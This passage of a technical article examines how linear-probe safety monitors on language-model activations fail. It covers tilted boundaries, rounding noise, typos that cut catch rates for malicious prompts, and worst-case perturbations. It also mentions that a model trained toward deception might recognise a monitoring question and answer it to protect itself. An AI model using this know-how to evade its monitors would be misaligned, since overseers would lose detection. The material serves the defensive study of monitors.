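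The condition matters because the penalty can overstate the damage when the boundary separates the data with room to spare. The opponent may then use some of the budget on examples whose loss stays at zero. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) lists related results for regression. In one of them, penalising the length of the weight vector is equivalent to guarding against a bounded change to the whole table of training data.

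The theorem gives limited protection because the budget c is shared across the whole training set. With 10,000 examples and c = 10, an opponent who moves all of them equally can move each by only 0.001. In deployment, every conversation can be perturbed by the full amount. If each of m training examples could move by c, the total movement would be mc and the corresponding penalty could be up to m times as large. Xu and colleagues consider this assumption too conservative for noise, which rarely pushes every example in its worst direction at once. It is closer to the threat for a safety monitor that may face deliberate attacks.

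The protection also applies only in the space where the classifier works. Xu and colleagues tried to show that, for support vector machines that first transform their inputs, robustness after the transformation carries over to the original inputs. Forghani and Sadoghi (2013) gave a counterexample in their *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"*. The result for linear classifiers still holds, but probes have a similar gap. Regularising a probe limits the effect of a given change to the activation, but not how far a change to the text moves the activation.

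### Training against the worst case

A developer can also give each example its own perturbation budget. Ordinary logistic regression has the loss log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), which falls as y f(x) rises. A perturbation of length ε can lower y f(x) by at most ε‖w‖, so the worst-case loss is exactly

log(1 + exp(−y f(x) + ε‖w‖))

If d is the example's distance to the boundary, counted as negative when the verdict is wrong, then y f(x) = ‖w‖d, and the loss becomes log(1 + exp(−‖w‖(d − ε))), which can be computed without searching for perturbations. This is the ordinary logistic regression loss with ε subtracted from every example's d.

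An ordinary weight penalty is added outside the logarithm. For example, in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to recognise grammatical sentences by minimising the average logistic loss plus α‖w‖², and chose α on held-out data. Such a penalty pulls on w equally hard however far the examples are from the boundary, and α doesn't correspond to any particular size of perturbation. In the worst-case loss, examples within ε of the boundary contribute a lot to the pull, while those much farther away contribute almost nothing.

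The earlier example activation, with a score of 1.5, a weight vector of length 0.5 and a margin of 3, illustrates the difference. Its ordinary loss is 0.20. Making w and b ten times as large reduces this to 0.0000003 without moving the boundary. With ε = 1, the worst-case loss also falls, from 0.31 to 0.00005, because the margin exceeds ε. With ε = 4, the same rescaling raises the worst-case loss from 0.97 to 5.0. Scaling up w and b therefore does not lower the worst-case loss on examples that a perturbation of length ε could flip. But if every training example can be more than ε from the boundary, widening the margins much further does little to reduce the worst-case loss, whereas a weight penalty still favours a shorter w.

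In the two-feature example, an ε of 0.05 would make the narrow feature almost useless. A probe that relied on it entirely would put the average example 0.01 from the boundary, which counts as 0.04 on the wrong side in the loss. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training on perturbed examples also removes the tilt in deep networks along directions in which the data vary little. For a linear probe, the formula makes this easy to check by measuring θ before and after such training.

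### Standardising features weakens the penalty

Rescaling every entry to a standard deviation of 1, as Khatri did, helps the optimiser but changes the penalty's effect. If an entry's original standard deviation is s, a weight of u after rescaling is a weight of w = u / s in the original units. A penalty on u² is therefore a penalty on s²w², so a large w adds little to the penalty when the entry has low variance.

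In the two-feature example, the standard deviations over both classes together are 1.118 and 0.01005. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation makes the penalty on the narrow feature's weight about 12,000 times weaker relative to the penalty on the wide feature's weight. With λ = 0.01, the distance from the class mean to the boundary is 0.97 without standardising and 0.011 with it. A stronger penalty can't restore the larger distance after standardising, because the distance rises only to 0.018 even as λ grows without limit.

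Tanay and Griffin found the same effect on the 3s and 7s. Standardising each pixel lowered the test error to 1.2%, but the boundary tilted by about 86°, more than with any of the seven penalties on the original pixels. The weights were largest for a few pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely have any ink. They also tried whitening, which rescales the data along its principal directions to give them all equal variance. The test error was 1.5%, but perturbations of length around 10⁻¹⁸ were enough to change the verdict. Rounding errors had left a trace of variance in directions that should have had none, and whitening had amplified it. This classifier was also sensitive to random perturbations.

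Xu and colleagues offer a defence of standardising. Using an ordinary penalty amounts to assuming that perturbations are equally large in all directions, while standardising first amounts to assuming that they are proportional to each feature's spread. The second assumption may be reasonable for rewordings, which can change an activation only in ways that the language model's own layers produce. It is less plausible for rounding errors or direct edits to activations. A developer who wants protection in all directions, but also wants the benefits of standardising for the optimiser, can standardise the features and compute the penalty, or the ε‖w‖ term, from the weights converted back to the original units.

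### Evidence from probes in 2026

In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe to detect malicious instructions planted in the web pages that an AI agent reads. They took activations from six layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that processes images and text. Combining them in five ways gave 107,520 numbers per step. The training set came from only 48 browsing sessions. On pages with a malicious banner, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.998.

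To check that the original result didn't come from memorised noise, Li and colleagues then shuffled the training labels at random and trained the probe again. The new probe separated the meaningless labels perfectly, with a training AUROC of 1.000, but scored 0.492 on the real labels of the test set, which is about chance. This also shows that we can infer little about a boundary in so many dimensions from a perfect fit. With far more weights than examples, some boundary fits almost any labelling, and many different boundaries fit the real one.

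The AUROC stayed between 0.994 and 0.998 across six regularisation settings spanning five orders of magnitude. The test set had 20 steps with a banner and 202 without, so this whole range corresponds to about 16 of the 4,040 pairs of one step with a banner and one without changing order. Regularisation may still matter for this probe, because AUROC can stay the same when the boundary tilts if the data vary little in the direction of the tilt. In Tanay and Griffin's experiment on digits, a similar range of penalties changed the boundary's tilt from 4° to 83°. Li and colleagues also standardised their features, which makes a strong tilt more likely.

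Even with a wide margin, this probe wouldn't have been a good detector. It also separated banners filled with scrambled letters from clean pages with an AUROC of 0.998, and it couldn't tell those banners from the malicious ones.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, studied probes that detect false or unsupported answers across three language models and three datasets. They classified examples by their position along the line between the two class means, which corresponds to a boundary with no tilt. This gave an average AUROC of 0.834. A version of the rule from the two-feature example, with Σ shrunk towards a multiple of the identity matrix, reached 0.920, and logistic regression with a weight penalty reached 0.952.

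They conclude that the signal is overwhelmingly a shift in the class means. Part of their evidence is that removing the direction between the means lowered detection to chance. This is weak evidence, because without that direction the two classes have the same mean, which leaves a linear classifier almost nothing to use. Stronger evidence is that a small neural network, which can use other kinds of differences, did no more than 0.002 better than logistic regression on any combination of model and dataset.

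A mean shift doesn't imply that the untilted boundary is good enough. If the scores were bell-shaped, AUROCs of 0.834 and 0.952 would correspond to catch rates of roughly 17% and 51% at 1% false alarms. These figures are rough because Lee and colleagues found that the activations weren't exactly bell-shaped. Some tilt therefore seems to help a lot when a monitor must keep false alarms rare. Too much tilt reduces even accuracy. Whitening the activations before fitting the probe reduced the AUROC from 0.952 to 0.790, and the best penalty was a strong one.

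Their results come from answers written in advance, each with a true and a false version. In a small test on text a model had generated itself, the same mean direction scored 0.477, no better than chance.

Neither study measured margins or tested the probes under attack, so it is unknown how much of either probe's tilt improved accuracy and how much only made the probe fragile. Finding out would take little extra work. For each penalty strength, one can convert the weights back to the original units and report the distribution of |f(x)| / ‖w‖ alongside the AUROC. Where several settings have nearly the same AUROC, as in Li and colleagues' sweep, this would show which has the widest margins.

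## Rounding errors: the smallest perturbation a deployed probe meets

Developers usually collect a probe's training activations once, on one machine with one set of settings. After deployment, the same model may run in a different number format or process a different number of requests at once, so the same text produces slightly different activations. Khatri found that this alone flipped about 0.08% of verdicts when the probe read a prompt and 2.8% when it read the twentieth token of the model's reply.

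### Why the same text gives different activations

Computers keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. After the leading digit, the float32 format stores 23 binary digits, float16 stores 10 and bfloat16 only 7. Float16 can't represent numbers above 65,504. Bfloat16 is less precise than float16 but has a much wider range, and it needs half the memory of float32, so language models commonly run in it.

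Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In bfloat16, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just large enough that adding it to 1 rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each addition rounds back down. In float32, both orders give the same result.

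A language model computes its activations from many long sums, and the order of addition depends on how many requests the server handles together. With a large batch of requests, each core of the graphics processor can compute whole sums. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum across several cores and combine the parts. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that the same calculation at the same batch size gives identical numbers every time. But the load on the server varies, so one user's activations depend on how many other people are using the service.

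### The experiment

Khatri used three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, with batches of 4, 8 and 16 in all three formats. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and messages as spam or ordinary. They read activations at four depths, from the third layer to the last, and at four positions: the last token of the prompt and the 5th, 10th and 20th tokens of the reply. The models always chose the most probable next token, so without rounding differences every run would have produced the same reply.

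Khatri excluded Gemma's float16 runs because the activations overflowed. That left 768 probes, a third of them linear and the rest small neural networks. Khatri tested each probe's accuracy in every available configuration. To count flips, Khatri took probes trained on float32 activations from the last layer and compared each probe's verdicts on the same example in two runs, making 488,070 comparisons at each position.

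The table shows results for different kinds of change. The shift is the typical distance between a prompt's activations in the two runs, as a fraction of the activations' length. The ranges cover the models.

| Difference between the runs | Shift in prompt activations | Flips on prompts | Different 20th token | Flips at the 20th token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in float32 | at most 0.00005% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
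| Batch size, in float16 | 0.13–0.17% | 0.018% | 3.6% | 0.63% |
| Float32 or float16 | 0.11–0.16% | 0.012% | 4.7% | 0.72% |
| Batch size, in bfloat16 | 0.5–1.3% | 0.143% | 25% | 3.6% |
| Float32 or bfloat16 | 0.4–1.0% | 0.117% | 32% | 4.4% |

The noise is about eight times as large in bfloat16 as in float16, which fits bfloat16 having three fewer binary digits of precision (2³ = 8). Training a probe in the same format as the deployed model doesn't remove the noise. On Gemma, changing the batch size within bfloat16 moved the activations slightly more than converting them from float32 did. The noise also has no steady direction, since activations at batch size 4 were as far from those at 8 as from those at 16, so an operator can't correct for it by adjusting the threshold.

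### Why so few verdicts flip on the same text

Across all changes of format and batch size combined, 0.076% of verdicts on prompts flipped. The running example shows why so few did. Its activation has length 100, so a 1% shift has length 1. A shift of that length in a random direction typically moves the score by 1 × 0.5 / √4,096, or about 0.008. The example's score is 1.5, nearly 200 times as large, so only examples almost on the boundary can flip.

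Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derives a formula for how often compressing a model changes its choice of next token. The same reasoning works for a probe. Let ρ be the share of examples per unit of margin, measured close to the boundary. An example flips if the noise moves it towards the boundary by more than its margin, and half of all random shifts go the other way. The flip rate is therefore about

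ρ × (average distance moved along w) / 2

A random shift of length 1 moves the example activation by 0.0125 along w on average. If 10% of all examples had margins below 1, spread evenly, the flip rate would be 0.1 × 0.0125 / 2, or about 0.06%. Khatri didn't report margins, so the 10% is an assumption, but the calculation shows that the flip rate can be this low even if some examples are close to the boundary.

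The formula also predicts that eight times as much noise causes eight times as many flips. On prompts, changing the batch size flipped 0.143% of verdicts in bfloat16 and 0.018% in float16, a ratio of eight. The match is partly luck, because the float16 figure comes from only about six flips. At the twentieth token, where there were more flips, the ratio was about seven on examples whose text was unchanged.

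Real rounding noise is not quite random in direction. Khatri found that it tends to be largest in the directions where the activations vary most, so a probe that relies on those directions picks up more noise than the random model predicts. By one measure, the activations effectively occupied at most 183 dimensions. If the noise were spread evenly over 183 directions and w lay entirely within them, a shift of length 1 would typically move the score by 0.5 / √183, or 0.037. That is five times the earlier estimate but only a fortieth of the example's score. This pattern also makes standardising less risky against rounding than one might expect, since the directions that standardising amplifies tend to carry less noise.

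In float32, changing the batch size flipped none of 201,960 verdicts. Many of these verdicts had almost no chance of flipping, because nearly all prompt activations for Llama and Qwen were identical to the last digit at every batch size, and the remaining differences were typically below a millionth of the activation's length.

### When rounding changes the text

A model picks its next token by comparing scores for every token in its vocabulary, and the top two are sometimes almost tied. In a case Yuan and colleagues show, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two replies continued from different words. Thinking Machines Lab sent the same question about Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. The 1,000 replies were identical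 for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

In Khatri's experiment, changing the batch size in bfloat16 changed the first generated token for 2.1% of examples but flipped only 0.14% of probe verdicts on the same prompts. The token therefore changed about 15 times as often as the verdict. By the twentieth token, the generated text differed between the two runs for a quarter of the examples.

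When rounding errors change the text of a reply, a probe that reads the reply gets a different input. The flip rate was 0.12–0.15% at each of the three reply positions when the two runs chose the same tokens at every recorded position, but 12.9% at the twentieth token when they did not. Examples with changed text made up a fifth of the comparisons and about 96% of the flips. Their flip rate stayed between 12.5% and 15.8% whatever had changed in the configuration. The number format thus determined how often the text changed, but had little effect on how often the probe's verdict flipped once it had.

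Even the 0.12–0.15% may include some replies whose text changed, because Khatri recorded only four positions and the text could have differed between them. On examples with matching text, the probes' accuracy also fell from 94.6% at the prompt to 87.7% at the twentieth token, which Khatri takes as a sign of smaller margins at later positions.

In these tasks the label applies to the original review or message, so when a verdict flips between runs, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. But when a safety probe classifies the model's reply, the verdict should change if rounding leads the model to write a harmful reply in one run and a harmless one in another.

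### Why accuracy hides most flips

Flips correct some mistakes and create others, and accuracy changes only by the difference. If 27 verdicts in 1,000 flip, 12 of them corrected and 15 newly wrong, accuracy falls by 0.3 percentage points although 2.7% of the verdicts have changed. Khatri found similar figures at the twentieth token, where accuracy changed by 0.31 points on average and 2.76% of verdicts flipped. The percentage of verdicts that flipped was about nine times the change in accuracy there, compared with twice the change on prompts.

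The ratio of flipped verdicts to the net change in correct verdicts grows with the number of flips. The probe is right about half the time on examples near its boundary, so a flip there is about as likely to correct a mistake as to make one. The net change therefore typically grows only with the square root of the number of flips. This makes accuracy least informative about flips when many verdicts have changed in both directions.

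Churn is the share of predictions that change between successive versions of a classifier. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) notes that two classifiers that are 90% and 91% accurate can disagree on 1% to 19% of cases. They disagree on 1% if the better one makes no new mistakes, and on 19% if the two never make a mistake on the same case. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that compressed language models often change many individual answers while their accuracy barely moves. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 such comparisons and found that typical churn was about five times the typical change in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 of the comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

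Measuring agreement on each example avoids this cancellation, but overall agreement can be misleading for a monitor that flags very little. Two monitors that each flagged 1% of conversations at random would agree on 98% of all conversations. Khatri also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two runs agree completely. It was 0.999 on prompts and 0.941 at the twentieth token. Reporting flips separately for each class also helps. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) retrained classifiers on resampled chemistry data and found churn two to four times as high in the rarer class on the most unbalanced datasets. Khatri found nearly equal rates for the two classes, 2.65% and 2.84%, but harmful conversations are much rarer than spam was in that experiment.

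### Making verdicts repeatable

Server software can add numbers in the same order at every batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab made this change, all 1,000 answers in its test were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) measured an average slowdown of 34% from this change in SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. *CoRun* (2026) instead keeps the shape of each calculation fixed, and its throughput is 15% to 324% higher than that of servers that use the same order at every batch size.

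Other aspects of serving besides batch size also cause variation. Servers often store intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuse them in later requests. *Same Request, Different Answer* (Patodiya, 2026) found that turning on this reuse changed what an AI agent did in 36% of 80 tasks at 16-bit precision and 75% at four-bit precision. *Vosti* (2026) reports that the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program, still produced mismatched numbers when the server processed requests in different ways.

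For a monitor, Khatri suggests the simpler option of saving the generated text and running the model over it again in a fixed configuration before applying the probe. An auditor can then reproduce the verdict on that text. The fixed configuration does not widen the margin, however, so an example almost on the boundary may get the same wrong verdict every time.

### From spam to safety

Khatri's results come from sentiment and spam tasks, with small batches and replies of at most 20 tokens. The flip counts combine linear probes with neural networks. On replies, the linear probes' accuracy changed by an average of 0.33 points between configurations, slightly more than the 0.24 and 0.28 points for the two kinds of network.

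Safety probes could be more or less stable than these. By the density formula, stability depends on how many examples score close to the threshold. A strict false-alarm limit puts the threshold where few ordinary conversations score, so few verdicts on them should flip. Harmful examples may be more concentrated near the threshold, as the positive examples were for AgentDecept's falsification probe.

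The closest safety evidence concerns whether models refuse harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, varied the batch size for three small models. An automatic scorer found changes in 0.51% of safety cases. One reviewer checked 63 apparent flips by hand and found that only 17 were real, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. When Kadadekar reran 55 of the suspected cases, 22 flipped with ordinary serving and none flipped with a fixed order of addition.

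None of these perturbations was chosen to do harm. In the running example, a worst-case perturbation of length 1 moves the score by 0.5, compared with 0.008 for random noise of the same length. If 10% of examples had margins below 1, as assumed earlier, worst-case perturbations of this length could flip all of them, about 160 times as many as random noise would.

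## Typing errors: a few characters that the model ignores and the probe does not

In the last section, rounding moved a prompt's activation vector by at most about 1.3% of its length. A typing error moves it much further. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured how far typos move a language model's activations and how many malicious prompts a linear probe misses as a result. With about three wrong characters per message, the share of malicious prompts the probe caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 12 percentage points.

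Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared three models' replies to 100 prompts with and without these typos. It judged that the models had interpreted the request the same way in about 99% of cases and had given essentially the same reply in about 88%. The probe is meant to detect malicious intent, which the typos don't change, so the correct verdict stays the same.

### How far one typo moves an activation

David and colleagues took 100 ordinary prompts of 100 to 300 words and replaced single letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. They used only replacements that kept the number of tokens the same, which let them compare activations token by token. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the activation at the misspelt token kept almost the same length but turned by 43° to 56° on average, depending on the model and layer.

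To compare this with a margin, we need a distance. If two activations both have length R and the angle between them is θ, the law of cosines gives a squared distance of 2R² − 2R² cos θ, which equals 4R² sin²(θ/2). The distance is therefore

2R sin(θ/2)

The activation in the running example has length 100 and a margin of 3. Rotating it by 43° moves it by 73, and rotating it by 56° moves it by 94. A rotation of less than 1.7° cannot flip the verdict, because it moves the activation by less than 3.

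Some rotation at the misspelt token is unavoidable, because the typo puts a different token there. Zenity Labs' *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't* (2026), a post about the study, notes that the average angle between unrelated prompts is only 34.6°, less than the rotation from a single typo. The comparison is misleading because the 34.6° was measured at the marker that ends the user's message, which is the same token in every prompt.

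The probe also reads the activation at that marker, so the chance of a flipped verdict depends on how much of the typo's effect reaches it. The rotation shrinks to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens, probably because each later token has its own embedding and draws on many earlier tokens besides the misspelt one. The model also seems to repair some typos. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) found that when Gemma 2 models produced the right word despite a typo, more of the neurons that respond to typos were active in the early-middle layers than when the models got the word wrong.

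The table shows how far different edits rotated the activation at the end marker in Llama-3.1-8B and what each rotation would mean in the running example.

| Edit | Tokens before the marker | Rotation at the marker | Distance moved | Typical change in score if the direction were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° | 5.9 | 0.05 |
| Neighbouring key | 10 | 4.7° | 8.2 | 0.06 |
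| Question mark replaced by a full stop | 1 | 7.9° | 14 | 0.11 |
| Question mark replaced by an unusual character | 1 | 26.4° | 46 | 0.36 |

All four distances exceed the margin of 3, so the margin doesn't rule out a flip from any of these edits. But the example's score is 1.5, and random shifts of these sizes would typically change it by at most a quarter of that. Whether typos flip many verdicts therefore depends on how closely their shifts line up with w, which David and colleagues did not report.

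In a short message, a typo's effect has fewer tokens over which to fade. Changing "What is the capital of France?" to "What is the capital of Crance?" rotated the activation at the end marker by 44°. Llama replied that the user probably meant France, and answered "Paris". When a second typo followed the first by 15 or 25 tokens, the rotation settled at 1.8 to 2 times what one typo alone would have caused.

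### The effect on a probe

For the probe experiment, David and colleagues collected 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets. About a third were malicious, including harmful requests, scams and attempts to plant instructions in text that a model reads. The rest included coding questions, customer support and creative writing. The probe's input was the activations in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the end marker. The team trained it on clean text from four-fifths of the prompts and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this five times so that each fifth served once as the test set.

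The researchers then edited each test message in up to five ways. They put a typo in the last word and another earlier, capitalised a letter too soon, replaced a final question mark with a full stop, and added or removed a final full stop. Few messages allowed all five edits, and an average of 3.3 characters changed per message. Most of the edits were close to the end of the message, so little text followed in which their effect could fade before the probe read the activation.

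The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but the catch rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Each test set held about 10,900 malicious prompts, so the number the probe missed rose from about 280 to about 1,590. Even the small drop in AUROC means that the share of malicious-harmless pairs the probe ranked in the wrong order nearly quadrupled, from 0.2% to 0.75%.

### Why a new threshold or a more complex classifier doesn't help

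David and colleagues measured the 85.4% catch rate after resetting the threshold so that 1% of harmless messages with typos scored above it. This reset would have fully restored the catch rate if typos had lowered every score by the same amount.

The typos brought the probe's output probabilities for malicious and harmless messages closer together. The probability fell by at least 0.49 for 5% of the malicious messages and rose by at least 0.185 for 5% of the harmless ones. If a harmless message scores higher than a malicious one, no threshold can classify both correctly. Lowering the threshold would catch more malicious messages, but even at a 5% false alarm rate, the probe caught 96.7% of those with typos. Getting back to 97.4% would therefore take more than five times as many false alarms as before.

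The probe's output for the median malicious message hardly changed, but the message's activation may still have changed, because the sigmoid flattens large scores. A fall in the score from 8 to 5 lowers the probability only from 99.97% to 99.3%, while an equal fall from 1.5 lowers it from 82% to 18%. The typos may have moved many scores by similar amounts and flipped only the verdicts with small margins.

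David and colleagues also trained a small neural network to read the same activation. It lost 12.5 points, about the same as the linear probe. They conclude that the reading position matters, rather than the classifier's complexity. Like the probe, though, the network had trained only on clean text, so nothing in its training pushed its boundary away from the activations that typos produce.

Other linear probes at this position might be less fragile. The researchers standardised the activations before training, a step that left the boundary strongly tilted in Tanay and Griffin's digit experiments. The researchers report no margins and don't compare different penalties, so we don't know how much a more strongly regularised probe would have lost.

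### Reading more tokens

A probe can read every token of a message and combine the results. Besides the mean, McKenzie and colleagues define rules that take the highest token score or the highest average over any window of consecutive tokens. An attention probe weights the tokens using a second learned vector, q. Out of n tokens, token t gets the weight

exp(q·x_t) / (exp(q·x₁) + … + exp(q·x_n))

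A typo in one token barely changes the mean token score of a long message. The maximum can change by as much as the misspelt token's score does, but only if that token had the highest score before the typo or has it afterwards.

David and colleagues tested five probe designs, following a classification by Kramár and colleagues. Besides the edits near the end of the message, they tried scattered typos, with a wrong letter in every second word. The table shows how many percentage points the catch rate changed, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The last three designs first pass each token's activation through a small neural network, so they are not linear probes.

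| Design | Edits mostly near the end | Scattered typos |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe at the end marker | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear probe on the mean of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Neural network, mean over all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Neural network, attention over all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Neural network, maximum over all tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Every design that reads many tokens almost eliminates the loss from edits near the end, but none does so for scattered typos. David and colleagues attribute the large loss in the third row to averaging, which gives misspelt tokens as much weight as any others, whereas attention and the maximum can ignore them. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because the mean of the last 16 tokens also weights tokens equally and lost only 4.5 points. It's also unclear whether attention is better than that mean, because attention's loss varied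 by about 1.8 points between the five test sets, more than the gap between the two designs.

Scattered typos also affect the model. Claude judged that the models had understood the same request in 91% of these cases but had given essentially the same reply in only 66%. Some of the probes' loss may therefore come from messages the model no longer understood properly.

Reading more tokens requires a new probe and far more activations, in both training and use. It can also make a probe worse on clean text. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.952 for a probe that reads the last token, compared with 0.853 for the mean over all tokens and 0.885 for the maximum. Tillman and Mossing also found that averaging over tokens, after scaling every activation to the same length, did much worse than reading the last one. Weighting tokens by attention doesn't reliably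 solve this, because the probe has to learn which tokens matter as well as how to classify them. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention did consistently worse than a plain mean when the training data were unbalanced.

### Training on text with typos

A developer who wants to keep reading a single token can add typos to the training data. David and colleagues applied a random mix of one to four kinds of edit near the end of each training message, then retrained the linear probe. Its catch rate on test messages with typos rose from 85.4% to 93.8%, recovering about 70% of the loss from typos. Its catch rate on clean text stayed practically the same, at 97.5%.

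The rule from the two-feature example suggests why training on typos reduces accuracy so little. In that example, a penalty of strength λ had the same effect as adding equal noise in every direction, which changed Σ to Σ + λI. Typos also add noise, with some covariance matrix T. If the shifts they cause average out to zero and don't depend on the class, training on them changes Σ to Σ + T. The probe then relies less on the directions in which typos move activations and can still use the others.

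The method adds no compute when the probe runs, but the developer has to run the language model over the altered training text and guess which errors users will make. Recovery was also incomplete even for errors that the probe had trained on, with catch rates from 93.8% to 98.0% for single kinds of edit.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in probes that separate true statements from false ones. They altered the statements in various ways, such as adding one to five character errors, and trained new probes on each altered version. AUROC still tended to fall as the text became less familiar to the model. This suggests that some alterations make true and false statements harder to separate in the activations themselves, and that retraining the probe can't fully fix this. But the trend combines typos with translation and unusual word order,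 so it doesn't isolate the effect of typos.

### Reading after a fixed suffix

The most effective remedy in *Latent Undertow* relies on the typo's effect fading over later tokens. The server adds a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens after the user's message, and the probe reads the activation at the end of it. The suffix asks the model to "take a moment to carefully reflect on the message above" and to give a complete and clear answer.

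The suffix doesn't affect the reply. A language model stores intermediate results for every token it processes and uses them when processing later tokens. Once the probe has read its activation, the server discards the stored results for the suffix, and the model writes its reply from the end of the user's message.

A probe retrained for the new position had a catch rate of 99.26% on clean text and 98.65% on text with typos. Typos lowered the catch rate by only 0.6 points, compared with 12 for the original probe, and the retrained probe did better on messages with typos than the original had done on clean ones.

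Distance from the typos may not fully explain this. In a separate test, David and colleagues found that putting the suffix in a block marked as coming from the system, rather than in the user's message, roughly halved the rotation at the end of the suffix, cutting it by about 9° in the final layer. The remaining 9° or so is a distance of 16 in the running example, more than five times the margin. This remaining shift may run mostly parallel to the boundary, or the suffix may separate the classes better and so widen the margins. The higher catch rate on clean text fits the second explanation.

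Tillman and Mossing, who worked at OpenAI, independently found evidence for applying the probe after a suffix, although they didn't test typos. As the suffix, they used a question to a version of GPT-4o about whether the preceding passage contained, for example, violence. A probe reading the last token after this question beat one reading the last token of the passage, most clearly when training examples were scarce, and did as well or better on new kinds of text. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) combines the two ideas by replacing the neutral suffix with a short classification instruction.

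A suffix containing a question about the monitoring task carries a risk that neutral text may avoid. Tillman and Mossing warn that a model whose training rewarded deception might recognise the question and answer it to protect itself, though they saw no sign of this in their experiments.

The suffix takes little compute to run. It added less than 4 milliseconds when the server handled one request, and 71 to 135 milliseconds when it handled 32 together. With 32 requests, that was about 35% of the processing time for the shortest prompts and 3% for the longest. The stored results take up 3.75 megabytes per request. The serving software must be able to add and discard the suffix, and a probe that checks a reply while the model is still writing it would need the suffix again at every check.

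Moving the reading position can also hurt a probe on some kinds of data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared probes at two positions four tokens apart, both in formatting that follows every user message. Accuracy on a set of harmful requests absent from training rose from 43% at the earlier position to 65% at the later one, but accuracy on malicious emails fell from 71% to 29%.

### How far the results apply

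The probe tests cover one layer of one model. The rotation and its fading looked similar in all three models, but their probes might not lose the same number of verdicts. Haller and colleagues found large differences between models. On simple true-or-false statements, AUROC fell most steeply in Llama-3.1-70B and hardly at all in Gemma-3-4B.

The typos are a stress test too. David and colleagues cite an estimate that over 40% of real messages to language models contain typing or grammatical errors, but they don't claim that their combination of edits matches what users type. A typical message may have fewer errors, or errors further from the end, in which case the probe's performance would drop less. They report results for retraining and for the suffix only on edits that are mostly near the end, so it is unclear how well either method handles scattered typos.

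All three authors work at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and uses probes of this kind, so they have an interest in showing that the problem has a solution that needs few resources. Their code, the model and the datasets are public, so others can check the results.

David and colleagues also tested the probes on unfamiliar data, retraining them with one dataset left out at a time and testing them on that dataset. On the seven datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts, the original linear probe had an average AUROC of 0.81, and its catch rate at 1% false alarms was 38.9% even without typos. That catch rate is about 58 points lower than on familiar data, a drop nearly five times as large as the one the typo suffix caused there.

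Typos lowered the 38.9% catch rate by another 3.5 points. The suffix raised the catch rate on clean text to 47.2% but did not reduce the loss from typos, which was 4.5 points. The effect of typos varied widely between datasets. Where the original probe still worked well, typos lowered its catch rate nearly as much as on familiar data. On one such dataset, the rate fell from 82.4% to 71.2%. On a different dataset, the probe caught only 2.4% of the malicious prompts even without typos, so typos could lower the rate very little.

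## Reworded prompts and new benchmarks: which boundaries keep their margin

A typing error changes one message, but when users start writing in a different style, or a company moves its monitor to a new product, every activation the probe reads may change in a similar way. Such a change can do more damage than typos, as David and colleagues found when they tested their probe on datasets left out of training. Whether a boundary still works depends on which differences between the classes carry over to the new data.

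### How a group of activations crosses a boundary

The prompts in a new benchmark have no original versions to compare them with, so we can't count flipped verdicts. Instead, we need to look at where each class falls relative to the boundary.

If rewording prompts in a new style adds the same vector to every activation, every score changes by the same amount, as with the single pattern that fooled the digit classifier. Any verdicts that flip then all flip in the same direction, whereas rounding errors flip a few verdicts near the boundary in both directions. As with typos, a new threshold fully corrects a shift shared by all scores, but it can't correct a loss of separation between the classes.

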